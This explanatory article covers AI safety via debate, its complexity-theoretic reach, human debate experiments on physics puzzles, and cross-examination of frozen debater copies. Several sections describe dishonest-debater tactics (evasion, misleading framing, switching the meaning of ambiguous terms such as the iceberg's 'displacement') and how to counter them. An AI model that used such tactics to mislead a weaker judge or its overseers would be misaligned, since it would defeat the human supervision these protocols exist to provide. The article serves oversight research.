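# Cross-examining frozen copies of a debater in AI safety via debate

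## Debate, its judge, and how its reach is measured

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems in which two of them argue for opposing answers to a question and a weaker judge picks the winner. Cross-examination lets a debater question frozen copies of its opponent. These copies are restored to an earlier moment of the debate, so they don't know what has happened since or what other copies have answered. A debater who faces such questions has to fix the details of its argument before it knows which of them will be attacked. In theory, this widens the range of questions that debate can settle from the complexity class PSPACE to NEXP.

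### The game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the underlying game while at OpenAI. They started from the fact that people can supervise some tasks more easily than others. A person can label a photograph, and a system can learn that task by imitation. People can't demonstrate a backflip in the body of a simulated robot, but they can watch two attempts and say which looks better, and a system can learn from those judgments. Some answers are too hard for a person even to judge, because a flaw in them may be too subtle to notice. One could train a second system to point out flaws, but a flaw it alleges might be bogus, and somebody would have to point that out, and so on. In a debate, two players continue this chain of criticism until the judge has enough to decide.

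Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit, after which a human judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), and training rewards only winning. Irving and colleagues suggest training by self play, the method behind the chess and Go program AlphaZero. Two copies of one network, with the same weights, play against each other, which keeps the debaters equally strong. Neither is told to lie. Each picks the answer it will defend, and both may pick the same one, although in the paper's own experiment, one side must defend the truth and the other a lie. After training, a user can read the opening answer without running the debate.

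The debaters' reward depends on truth only through the judge, who might be told to pick "the agent who said the most useful true thing". Whether the reward then favours honesty depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this claim as empirical, and it could hold in one setting and fail in another.

"AI safety via debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. If Alice had switched to Hawaii on her second turn, she would have lost, because switching concedes that Bali is better than Alaska. The debate never covers other considerations, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's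 mild summers. The full case for the right answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows only one branch. The hope is that one branch is enough when both players are strong and each picks the arguments that most damage the other's case.

The paper's one experiment measured the effect of commitment, which cross-examination is meant to secure. Two programs, one arguing for the true identity of a handwritten digit and the other for a false one, took turns revealing single pixels to a classifier that saw nothing else. Given six random pixels, the classifier identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won 74.4% of games if the liar could leave its false digit open until the end, and 88.9% if the liar had to name it at the start. The gap was wider with four pixels, at 59.7% and 85.2%. The classifier was the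 same in both versions, and a correction for noise in the search accounts for only a point or so, so nearly all of the gain came from making the liar choose a false digit before its opponent revealed any pixels. Frozen copies are a way to get the same kind of commitment to a whole argument instead of a single digit.

### Five classes of problem

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to measure how much a debate can settle. The theory sorts yes-or-no problems by how much time or memory an algorithm needs as the length of the question, $n$, grows. A quantity is polynomial if it grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$, and exponential if it grows no faster than 2 raised to a polynomial in $n$. At $n = 100$, $n^3$ is a million and $2^n$ has 31 digits.

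| Class | What puts a problem in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm solves it in polynomial time | Given a logical formula and a value for every variable, is the formula true? |
| NP | Every yes-answer has a proof of polynomial length that one can check in polynomial time | Can one complete this Sudoku, on a grid of any size? |
| PSPACE | An algorithm solves it in polynomial memory, however long it takes | Two players take turns setting the variables of a formula. Can the first player always make it true? |
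| EXP | An algorithm solves it in exponential time | On a chessboard of any size, with no fifty-move rule, can White force a win from this position? |
| NEXP | Every yes-answer has a proof of exponential length that one can check in exponential time | A short circuit describes an exponentially long formula. Does some setting of the variables make that formula true? |

Mennicke (2025), in *Complexity Theory Lecture 10*, uses Sudoku and chess as examples of this kind. Both must allow boards of any size, because a fixed-size board has only finitely many positions, and a large enough lookup table could hold the answer for each.

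Each class contains every class above it in the table. NP lies inside PSPACE because an algorithm can try every candidate proof in turn, reusing the same memory for each one. PSPACE lies inside EXP because a machine with $m$ bits of memory has only about $2^m$ distinct states. If it returns to one of them it loops forever, so any computation that finishes does so in exponential time.

It is mostly unknown how far these complexity classes differ. NP is provably strictly smaller than NEXP, so at least one of the inclusions between them must be strict, but nobody knows which. Bun (2023) notes in *Lecture Notes 7* that even P = PSPACE remains unrefuted, though it would imply P = NP and hardly anyone believes it. Most theorists also believe that PSPACE is strictly smaller than NEXP, but nobody has proved it. The theoretical gain from cross-examination depends on that unproven separation. If PSPACE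 equalled NEXP, frozen copies would not expand the set of problems debate can decide in theory, though they might still help in practice.

### Why debate reaches PSPACE

In the formal model, a polynomial-time algorithm $H$ replaces the human judge. It reads the question $q$ and the transcript, then outputs a verdict. With no debaters, $H$ can decide only problems in P. If Alice, who argues for yes, can show $H$ one string $x$, the answer is yes when some $x$ makes $H$ answer yes, written $\exists x\, H(q,x)$. Problems of this form make up NP. If Bob, who argues for no, can then reply with a string $y$, Alice wins only if her $x$ makes $H$ answer yes for every $y$, written $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$. Each further statement adds a quantifier, $\exists$ for Alice and $\forall$ for Bob. Any fixed number of statements gives one level of the polynomial hierarchy, and a number that can grow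 polynomially with the length of the question gives PSPACE.

A formula from Bun shows the game at its smallest:

$$\exists x\, \forall y\, \exists z\; (x \text{ or } y) \text{ and } z$$

Alice sets $x$, Bob sets $y$, Alice sets $z$, and the judge works out whether the part after the quantifiers is true. Alice should open with $x$ = true. The bracket is then true whatever Bob does, and she wins by setting $z$ = true. If she opens with $x$ = false, Bob can set $y$ = false, which makes the bracket false, and she loses whatever $z$ she picks. The formula is true because Alice has a winning strategy, but a debate on it gives the right answer only if she finds that strategy. If the last quantifier were "for all", Bob would set $z$ as well, and the formula would be false because he could win against any opening by setting $z$ = false. In all of these games, the judge only has to substitute three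 values into a short expression.

Formulas like this cover all of PSPACE, because any PSPACE problem can be translated into one in polynomial time. The translation that Bun and Mennicke both give works like a small debate. Suppose Alice claims that a machine with $m$ bits of memory accepts after a run of up to $2^m$ steps. She writes down the full contents of its memory at the halfway point, Bob picks the half of the run that he disputes, and they repeat this on that half. After $m$ rounds only a single step is left, which the judge can check. If Alice's claim is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she names, so Bob always has something to attack. If her claim is true, she can name the true midpoints and leave him nothing to attack. The transcript is about $m^2$ bits long, even though the run can have exponentially many steps. This works only because Alice can write out the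 whole memory in one statement, which she can't do for the exponentially large objects of NEXP.

Irving and colleagues apply the same halving to counting the primes below $2^n$. The best known algorithm for this takes time around $2^{n/2}$. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, so is one of the half counts, and Bob says which. After $n$ rounds one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The rest of the judge's work is addition and subtraction. They also prove that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge under which optimal play gives the right answer in polynomially many steps.

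### Why it stops there

An algorithm can also work out who would win a debate without the debate being held. Suppose the transcript is at most $m$ bits long, with $m$ polynomial in $n$. The algorithm fills the transcript with 0s, runs $H$ on it and records the winner. It then changes the last bit to 1, runs $H$ again and records the new winner. If Alice chose that bit, she wins the position before it if she wins at least one of the two continuations; if Bob chose it, she must win both. The algorithm then steps back another bit and repeats the process, until it has a winner for the empty transcript.

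This backtracking search takes exponential time, since a 1,000-bit transcript allows $2^{1000}$ possible games. But it needs only polynomial memory, because it can erase each finished branch and reuse the space. At any moment it stores the current transcript, a record of which values it has tried for each bit, and the working memory of $H$. The course notes *14.4. PSPACE-Complete Problems* count memory the same way for quantified formulas, where the depth of the recursion is at most the length of the formula and each level stores only a little.

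PSPACE puts no limit on time, so every question that debate can settle is in PSPACE, even with a cleverer judge, as long as the judge still runs in polynomial time. Together with the theorem above, this shows that debate can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) starts from this equality. The search assumes that the transcript is the whole game, so that each move can depend on everything before it. A frozen copy breaks this assumption because it has to answer without seeing the moves made after it was frozen.

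### What "reach" claims for the judge

The reach of a protocol is the class of questions it answers correctly under optimal play with a polynomial-time judge. Optimal play means that each debater uses the best strategy that exists, with no limit on computing power. The formal requirement from Brown-Cohen and colleagues is that, on every input, the debater with the correct answer must have a strategy that forces the correct verdict whatever the other debater does.

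Debate reaches PSPACE only if the debaters play well, so the result does not show that the judge could check the answer to a PSPACE problem alone. In the false version of the formula, Bob sets both $y$ and $z$. If Alice opens with $x$ = true and Bob blunders by setting $z$ = true, Alice wins and the verdict is wrong, even though the transcript shows the same values as a properly played game on the true version. The judge has checked only that the expression comes out true for one setting of the variables, and relies on Bob to have taken a better move if there was one. Without Bob, the judge would need Alice's complete strategy, with a reply to every sequence of moves he might make. If Bob has 50 one-bit moves, there are about $10^{15}$ such sequences. Shorter evidence may exist. As *14.4. PSPACE-Complete Problems* points out, if NP equalled PSPACE, every true quantified formula would have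 some short, easily checked evidence of its truth. Nobody knows what such evidence would look like, and few theorists expect to find any.

The judge does not need to read most of the transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have Alice append a gate-by-gate record of the judge's own computation, and let Bob point to one gate she got wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the value Alice claims for that gate and the values of its two inputs, which total $\log_2 m + 3$ bits for a computation of $m$ gates. (They also call this cross-examination, although it involves no frozen copies.) They say around 20 bits suffice for a question a million bits long. That looks optimistic as a general figure. They prove that roughly 20 bits is the minimum for any question of that length whose answer depends on all its bits, and by their formula a judge whose computation used $n^2$ gates would need about 43. That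 is still very little to read, but it is enough only if Bob can be relied on to find the bad gate.

Irving and colleagues acknowledge that the complexity results are "analogies only". They do not expect trainable systems to solve everything in PSPACE, and they note that the model unrealistically assumes a judge who never makes a mistake and debaters with unlimited computing power. Real training will get near optimal play at best, and they offer only a hope, "far from a solid argument", that debaters near the optimum would still try to be honest. The theorem's judge also has an easier task than a human judge because each symbol in a formula has one fixed meaning, while an English phrase often has several, and this difference turned out to matter a good deal.

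## How ambiguous claims defeated the early debates

In 2018, lying in a debate looked hard. Irving and colleagues had built a website where two people argued about whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog, in front of a judge who couldn't see it. The debaters could write anything and draw rectangles on the photograph, but the judge saw the rectangles on a blank background. Each debater could also reveal one pixel. If the honest debater pointed to the cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass, and the honest debater could answer that grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Eventually the liar couldn't plausibly explain some pixel, and the honest debater revealed it. The honest debater usually won, though these games were informal.

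In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI then tried questions that no pixel could settle. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues reported the results in *Writeup* in February 2020. Lying turned out to be much easier on these questions, and the hardest problem to fix was that a dishonest debater could keep changing what their words meant.

### Experts arguing before lay judges

The debaters were people standing in for AI systems. A physicist paid according to how good their answers look to a layperson will give lazy and wrong answers, and an AI system trained on the same reward would learn to do the same. The team hoped to find rules under which human experts do best by being honest, and then to train AI systems under those rules. Failure to find such rules for people would be a bad sign for AI systems that know far more than their judges.

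In each debate, one expert honestly defended the correct answer, while another defended a clearly worse one. The judge did not know the subject. The target was for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a good grasp of physical concepts but little calculation. One puzzle is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team had also tried questions about a text that the judge could see only in short quotations. They settled on physics partly because debaters have to use concepts that confuse the judge, as advanced AI debaters presumably would too.

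Good questions were hard to find. Each had to be one that attentive judges would often get wrong, but the debaters had to be sure of the answer and understand the reason for it. A puzzle about slinkies failed because neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation of what a slinky does, even though videos show it clearly. Several other questions looked promising until somebody tried to write the dishonest argument and found a reasonable case for the "wrong" answer.

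The original, more conventional plan was for debaters to take turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time, and for many workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge the transcripts. The team would compare the workers' accuracy with that of judges who had seen only the question. They would also make a harder comparison, with judges who had seen the question and one explanation, which might support either the right answer or a wrong one.

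Mechanical Turk workers tend to rush, and the team doubted that even careful screening would get good data from them. But smart, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters, and who spent about an hour on a debate, still didn't reach the right verdict reliably. The team concluded that the format was at fault, and replaced the statistical comparisons with the 90% target. Beating a baseline by a few points would not have shown the systematic advantage that honesty should have in theory. The new target was also quicker to check, so the team could change the rules, hold a few debates among themselves and repeat.

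The team later returned to paid judges. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* (December 2020) that workers from another platform, Positly, also gave poor judgements, at least partly because they were inattentive or reasoned badly. The team then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics condition ensured that the debates would be hard for them.

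The 2019 work produced a list of dishonest strategies, with examples, but no win rates. In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Barnes said "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for the work. The examples show that the strategies exist and that ordinary people can find them, but they are little evidence of how often the strategies would work on new judges.

### Evasion and framing

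In theory, the honest debater finds the flawed part of the opposing argument and the debate then focuses on that part. In free-text debates, the honest debater had no way to enforce this. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend to misunderstand it or complain that it was too vague to answer, and judges struggled to keep track of which objections still stood. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The opponent understood the question but asked what "varying" meant, and added an unrelated question to take control of the conversation. In many debates, the two sides never identified a specific disagreement and just repeated slightly different versions of their most persuasive points.

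Filan asked whether this was only a problem of reading comprehension, which a clever enough judge would not have. Barnes thought it was more than that. If two physicists discuss a problem you don't understand, and each says the other has made a mistake, you can't tell which alleged mistake to look into, however closely you read. The debaters know, so the rules have to let them decide where the debate goes next.

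A dishonest debater can steer towards something pointless and hope for a draw. To discourage this, the 2020 rules require a debater to give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. An honest debater who has spotted a real flaw can do this several times, because reaching the flaw wins the debate and makes up for the lost points. A dishonest debater who is attacking a sound argument keeps losing points without finding a flaw.

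Dishonest debaters also controlled the framing, a subtler trick than evasion. They would break the problem down in the wrong way, then make claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that breakdown. An honest debater who spent the debate attacking this case seemed to do worse than one who built their own. This is a difficulty for the theory because the mistake is in the step from the claims to the conclusion, so there is no false claim to zoom in on.

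Barnes and colleagues responded by making the game symmetrical. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, and then each attacks the other's. Moving simultaneously removed any advantage from speaking first or last. Debaters may object to a single claim or to the way the claims fit together. By late 2020, every round also included an explicit question about which overall answer its claims support, so that an honest debater could make the misleading step the topic of the next round.

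### Debating one claim at a time

The team's main remedy for evasion was recursion, in which each round is about a single point from the round before. In the rules of early 2020, a debater supports a position with two to four short claims. The position and claims share a limit of 250 characters, and the debater's objections to the other side share a separate limit of 250. The opponent concedes or challenges each objection. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round, and this continues until no challenged objection is left or the debate reaches a preset depth. The judge then decides who won the last round, which should be about something very narrow, and that debater wins the whole debate.

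Under these rules a debater could no longer change the subject, but could still change the meaning of a word from one round to the next. Suppose the dishonest debater wants to establish a false conclusion $Y$. They pick an ambiguous claim $X$ and argue:

1. $X$ is true.
2. $X$ implies $Y$.

$X$ has a weak reading, $X_1$, which is true but doesn't imply $Y$, and a strong reading, $X_2$, which implies $Y$ but is false. Because $Y$ is false, no reading can both be true and imply $Y$. So the argument fails on every reading, at step 2 on $X_1$ and at step 1 on $X_2$. The dishonest debater says they meant $X_1$ if the honest debater challenges step 1, and $X_2$ if the honest debater challenges step 2. Either way, the challenged step is now true, and the honest debater loses the next round.

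Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. In ordinary conversation, a listener hears both versions and may notice the switch. In a recursive debate, the final round covers only one of the two steps, and $X$ has a sensible meaning there, so the judge has no chance to notice. The liar in the 2018 digit experiment had a similar freedom when it didn't have to name its false digit at the start.

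For example, the dishonest debater might claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7), and argue that three of them are in the range up to 5 and two are between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, both counts are correct, but adding them counts 5 twice. If "between" excludes 5, the ranges don't overlap, but the upper one contains only 7, so the second count is wrong.

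The judge can't simply rule against anyone who speaks ambiguously, because nobody can define every term in 250 characters, so the honest debater will be ambiguous too. When a claim has only two readings, the honest debater can ask which one the opponent means before choosing a step to challenge. The problem is more serious when no explanation short enough for the judge to read would make the claim clear, given everything else that needs explaining. Then at least two readings survive any clarification, and the dishonest debater can wait to see which step is challenged before committing to one. Recursion makes this worse because it separates a claim from the surrounding argument, which often made its meaning clear.

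Other kinds of ambiguity had simpler remedies. France has no king, so it is unclear whether "The King of France is bald" is false or neither true nor false. To avoid this problem, the team stopped asking judges whether claims were true and instead asked which of two answers was better. For vague wording in the physics puzzles, they appointed a "question-definer", who knew about as much physics as a judge and ruled on what the question meant. This person saw neither the debate nor the right answer, so the rulings couldn't depend on which side they would help.

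### What "the displacement due to the iceberg" can mean

The problem first came up in a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. The debaters needed to talk about "the displacement due to the iceberg", which sounds precise enough. Barnes and colleagues list several reasonable ways to understand it:

| What is unclear | Possible readings |
|---|---|
| What counts as the iceberg | The ice alone, or the ice together with the air bubble |
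| What "due to" refers to | The volume of ice below the waterline, or the larger displacement caused by the weight of the ice, which includes the volume of air below the waterline |
| What "weight" means, if weight is the cause | Mass times gravity, or the actual downward force, which is slightly less because the surrounding air buoys the iceberg up |
| What the iceberg displaces | Water, air or both |

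If these choices were independent, the phrase would have 18 readings. Some combinations would be odd, but any of the differences could affect whether a sentence containing the phrase is correct.

The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the tub overflows. Here $X$ is "the displacement of the iceberg increases" and $Y$ is "the water spills over". Suppose the ice weighs as much as 100 litres of water. As long as it floats, it displaces 100 litres (ignoring the tiny weight of the air). At first, those 100 litres might consist of 80 litres of ice and 20 litres of trapped air below the waterline. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice sinks until 100 litres of ice are under water. The argument sounds right because the displacement of the ice alone has gone up by 20 litres, but the displacement of ice and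 air together is still 100 litres, so the water level hasn't moved.

So $X$ is true of the ice alone, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. The tub would overflow if the ice and air together had a larger displacement, but their combined displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater talked about the ice when asked to defend the increase, and about the whole iceberg when asked to defend the overflow.

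The honest debater could try to explain the switch to the judge. Barnes and colleagues suggest a sentence saying that the opponent needed the total displacement to rise in the earlier round but is now defending only a rise in the ice's displacement. The sentence is about 220 characters long, nearly the whole allowance for a round of objections, and to follow it the judge has to compare two rounds while keeping two kinds of displacement apart. The researchers found that such explanations sometimes worked but weren't reliable. They expected the problem to get much worse with concepts harder than volume and displacement, which are fairly easy.

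The team looked for ways to make debaters commit to their meanings in advance. Barnes considered having each debater write down every claim they might want to use, and allowing only moves that referred to the list. She decided this was hopeless because a debate can go in too many directions, and an opponent will look for a question that the list doesn't cover. The team eventually separated the two readings of "the iceberg" by asking a frozen copy of the debater a question.

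Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 about concepts that the judge doesn't understand, but they also gave an example in which the judge's ignorance does no harm. Two debaters disagree about a proof thousands of pages long and narrow the dispute to one inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who has never heard of either term can still see that the conclusion follows from statements both debaters accept, because a mathematical term keeps its meaning from one line to the next. Barnes and colleagues were also fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics, and chose physics puzzles partly because they wanted to study fuzzier reasoning.

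### States too large for the transcript

Ambiguity can also arise in a completely formal debate if a debater has to describe something longer than the transcript. Barnes and colleagues show this with the halving method for long computations, which requires the debater to write out the machine's state (the full contents of its memory) at each halfway point.

Now suppose a machine runs for $2^n$ steps and has a state larger than the whole transcript. With $n = 100$, the state could have around $10^{30}$ bits, while the judge might read a few thousand. The dishonest debater falsely claims that the machine starts in state $A$, passes through $B$ at the halfway point and ends in $C$. They can describe $B$ only in a few words or symbols, which fit a vast number of exact states.

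In the first round, the honest debater can still cope. Exactly one state, call it $B_A$, follows from $A$ after half the run. Barnes and colleagues also take it that exactly one state, $B_C$, leads to $C$ in the remaining time, which is true if every step of the computation can be run backwards. These two states can't be the same, or $A$ really would lead to $C$, so they differ in at least one bit. The honest debater asks for the value of that bit in $B$. If it matches $B_A$, then $B$ isn't $B_C$ and can't lead to $C$, so the second half is false. If it matches $B_C$, the first half is false. (Barnes and colleagues give these two cases the other way round, which looks like a slip.)

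This depends on knowing both ends of the run exactly. A couple of rounds later, the dispute is about some stretch in the middle, and the dishonest debater claims that the machine is in state $U$ at time $i$, in $V$ at time $(i+j)/2$ and in $W$ at time $j$. By now all three are short descriptions of enormous states. Exponentially many readings of $V$ may follow from some reading of $U$, and exponentially many may lead to some reading of $W$, even if no reading of $V$ does both. The dishonest debater picks a reading of $V$ that follows from $U$ if the honest debater challenges the first half, or one that leads to $W$ if the honest debater challenges the second. This is the same trick as with the iceberg, but with exponentially many readings to choose from.

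Asking for single bits no longer helps. In the first round, the honest debater could compare two definite states and ask about a place where they differed. Now there is a huge family of possible states on each side, and there may be no single bit that separates the two families. A debate of polynomial length allows only polynomially many questions, and after they are all answered, the dishonest debater may still have readings left that would make either half true. The honest debater knows that the claim is false but can't tell which half to challenge.

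This shows where the halving method breaks, but it doesn't prove that no other method could work. The backtracking search proves that debate stops at PSPACE. The link to the physics debates is only an analogy. Describing an iceberg doesn't take $10^{30}$ bits, and a patient judge with an hour and a diagram could probably learn all the meanings of "displacement". But in both cases the description has to be longer than the debate allows, so the dishonest debater can choose its meaning after seeing the challenge. Frozen copies prevent this because the dishonest debater has to answer questions about $V$ without knowing which half is under attack.

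## What it means to question a frozen copy

Barnes wanted debaters to commit to their meanings in advance, but they couldn't write down every claim they might need. She told Filan that she discussed the problem with Christiano, who mentioned it to Chelsea Voss. Voss, who had done a project on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested questioning a version of the debater that lacks the later knowledge. Debaters then don't need a list, because a saved copy can answer whichever question turns out to matter, as though the question had been asked straight away.

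Cross-examination also fixes what a statement means. Barnes and colleagues defined the meaning of a debater's statement as the clarification its author would have given right after writing it, before learning what came next. Under this definition, a debater who wrote "the iceberg" in round two can't decide in round five what the phrase meant. In the comments on their writeup, they applied the same definition to questions that debaters write. They were less sure about the question that opens the debate, because a human asks it and its meaning may depend on things the human doesn't know yet.

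### The 2020 rules

A debater may cross-examine instead of making an argument. Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues published, this works as follows:

1. The debater picks a piece of text from earlier in the debate and writes a question about it of at most 200 characters. The text can be a claim, an objection or an answer from an earlier cross-examination.
2. The system creates a copy of the text's author as it was directly after writing the text.
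3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
4. The debater may repeat the question a moderate number of times, for example ten, and chooses which answer to show.
5. The question and the chosen answer go into the transcript in place of an argument, with a note of whose copy answered.

Suppose the dishonest debater makes a claim in round two, and in round five the honest debater questions a copy of its opponent frozen at that claim. The copy has the debate up to that point and the argument it was trying to make. It has no information about which claims the honest debater went on to challenge, how its later self defended them, or what the other copies answered. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes a diagram in which Bob, on his second turn, questions a copy of Alice from her first turn, which lacks the two moves in between.

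Questioning a frozen copy is easy when the debater is a language model whose weights stay fixed during the debate, because its only memory of the debate is the text it receives as input. To question an earlier copy, one cuts the text off after the claim, adds the question and runs the model again. Nobody can reset a person's memory this way, so the team had to devise substitutes for this procedure when the debaters were human.

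A debater can also ask a follow-up question about an earlier answer, which helps if that answer was itself ambiguous. The new copy dates from just after that answer, so it has access to the first question and its own reply, but not to the later rounds.

The questioning happens outside the main debate. In the original game, the judge sees every statement, but here the judge sees only the exchanges that a debater chooses to show, each at most 400 characters. Many exchanges never need to reach the judge, because the honest debater can use an answer privately to decide which claim to challenge, and needs to quote it only if the opponent later says something different.

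### Copies that remember nothing of the debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives a more formal definition. Both debaters and the judge can query "independent, non-communicating copies" of either debater, and the judge may read selected parts of the transcript instead of all of it. For language models, the paper suggests either running several copies of the model or, with fewer resources, querying the same model with any previous messages in the debate removed from its context. The resulting copy has no memory of the debate, whereas a copy under the 2020 rules keeps everything up to the statement in question.

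| | Barnes and colleagues, 2020 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose copy answers | The author of the text in question, normally the opponent | Either debater |
| What the copy remembers | The debate up to and including that text | The original problem, but no messages (for a language model) |
| Who may ask | The debaters | The debaters and the judge |
| What the judge sees | The exchanges that a debater chooses to show | The parts of the transcript it chooses to read, and the answers to its own questions |

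Whether the copy remembers the debate matters in the physics debates. A copy with no memory of it can't say what "the iceberg's displacement" meant in the third claim, because it doesn't know what the third claim was. You could paste the claim into the question, but the copy would then be interpreting a sentence it doesn't remember, and its guess would not show what the debater meant. A question about a formal computation, such as "What does the machine write at step 4,012?", has the same meaning with or without the debate, so removing every message does no harm. Removing the messages also means that the debater must have its answer ready from the start.

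Letting the judge ask questions wouldn't have helped much in the physics debates either, because a judge who can't follow the physics doesn't know which parts to question. Questions are more useful in a formal protocol, where one debater can point to a single step and the judge can check what the other debater says at that step.

Cross-examination in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) again lets a debater erase the opponent's memory of the current context. The debater can do this at any point, ask the opponent to commit to whether a proposition is true or false, and carry the answer back into the main debate. The question is about what the opponent believes rather than what it meant by an earlier phrase, so the missing context isn't a problem as long as the proposition makes sense on its own.

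*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) uses the term more loosely. It calls the opposing debater the "cross-examiner", whose main job is to read each claim and either accept it or abort the debate. If it aborts, the judge checks that claim. The cross-examiner can do this job without asking the other debater what it meant. The protocol queries copies of both debaters, but only to obtain random numbers.

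### Counting the primes up to 20

Barnes and colleagues illustrate their rules with a debate in which the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. Four of them (11, 13, 17 and 19) are above 10, so the honest debater looks for the extra prime in the lower half and objects that there are four primes up to 10, not five.

In the next round, the dishonest debater defends the total of five by repeating the ambiguous count described earlier, with three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". Before objecting, the honest debater asks a copy what "between 5 and 10" means, "using '<', '>' and '='". Asking for symbols makes it harder for the copy to answer with another vague phrase. The copy replies that the range is greater than 5 and at most 10.

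This definition makes the second count false, so the honest debater objects that there is one prime between 5 and 10, not two. The judge has to settle only this last disagreement and can do so by checking five numbers.

If the copy had said that the range includes 5, objecting to the count would have lost the debate, so the honest debater would have objected to adding the two counts. The dishonest debater therefore loses on either definition, but the honest debater has to know which one applies before choosing an objection.

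In this example, the question comes before any objection to the two counts, so the live debater, like the copy, wouldn't yet have known which count would be attacked. Asking the live debater directly would have worked nearly as well. The copy becomes more valuable later, when the live debater does know. An argument of several claims contains many words that could be ambiguous, and nobody can tell at the start which of them will matter. The honest debater would have to clear up all of them immediately if it had no copies to question. Copies let it wait until round five to ask about a word from round two and still get the answer it would have got in round two.

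### Consistent, contradictory or evasive answers

The dishonest debater in the iceberg debate says that the iceberg's displacement increases when the trapped air escapes, and that the tub therefore overflows. The honest debater asks a frozen copy of the dishonest debater whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline, or only the ice. The convenient answer depends on which step the honest debater will challenge, which the copy doesn't know. It can stick to one meaning, give different answers on different occasions, or refuse to choose.

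The copies usually answer "only the ice". With that meaning, the claim that the displacement increases is true but doesn't cover the total, so the honest debater challenges the step from the increase to the overflow.

The copies usually answer "the ice and the air". Given that answer, the claim that the displacement increases is false, so the honest debater challenges it.

In both cases, the honest debater relies on the more common answer and needs to quote only one example of it, which is why it gets ten attempts and can choose freely among them. If a copy gives some answer more than half the time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting that answer at least once in ten attempts is more than $1 - 1/2^{10}$, or about 99.9%. The honest debater can then choose a challenge that suits that answer. If the live opponent switches to the other meaning to escape, the quotation contradicts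 it.

Answering at random doesn't help the dishonest debater. If its copies say "only the ice" half the time and "the ice and the air" half the time, there is a 99.8% chance that ten attempts will produce both answers. The honest debater can then quote a copy against whichever meaning the opponent adopts. However, being free to choose which answer to quote also lets a dishonest debater keep questioning an honest debater's copies until one makes a mistake.

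Quoting the copy lets the judge compare what the opponent said a phrase meant with what it says now. Without the quotation, the honest debater might have given the 220-character explanation, and the judge would have had to work out that the opponent had used the phrase in two ways and trust the honest debater's account. The question and answer together can be longer than that explanation, so quoting the copy doesn't necessarily save the judge any reading.

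**The copies refuse to choose, or say that neither option is right.** Barnes and colleagues have a weaker remedy for this. They hope the honest debater can rephrase the question to meet the objection and, if the copy still won't answer, show the judge a quotation that makes the evasion obvious. But "neither" can be a truthful answer, because the iceberg's "displacement" has more than two reasonable readings. A judge who doesn't know much physics would have to decide whether the question or the answer was at fault.

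The team's main reply is that an evasive debater who refuses to commit to anything specific will eventually have nothing to argue with. Suppose the honest debater asks whether some claim $C$ is true, and the copy says that $C$ is framed in the wrong way and isn't really true or false. If the dishonest debater later uses $C$ in its argument, the honest debater can show the judge that answer. This reply is convincing when the dishonest debater needs the same claim that the copy refused, but less so if it can rely on something close to $C$ in different words. Barnes and colleagues themselves thought that some dishonest strategy might break cross-examination, probably by mixing evasion with inconsistency.

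Debaters can also question copies to establish what they agree on. Before the main argument starts, each debater can ask a copy of the other whether it accepts various basic claims. Under the rules, the judge must assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so the judge can take any claim that both accept as true. The debaters can then build on those claims without defending them.

### Follow-up questions, votes and witnesses

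Unlike a frozen copy, a debater answering a follow-up question in the live debate has read everything so far and can see which answer would help its case. The exchange also uses up some of the judge's limited reading time. Live questions are still useful when the judge is confused. The debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) combined free text and quoted evidence with interaction between judge and debaters. A judge who wants to know how the latest objection affects an earlier point has to ask the live debater, because a copy frozen before the objection has never seen it.

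One commenter on the 2020 writeup suggested questioning the live opponent instead of rewinding. A debater would ask its question as soon as it suspected the opponent of exploiting an ambiguity. If the answer made the current line of attack useless, the debater would abandon it and start again on the other step. The commenter thought this would be more secure, though longer. It does commit the opponent to an answer, but the debater may waste several rounds in the process, while questioning a copy leaves the main debate at the same point.

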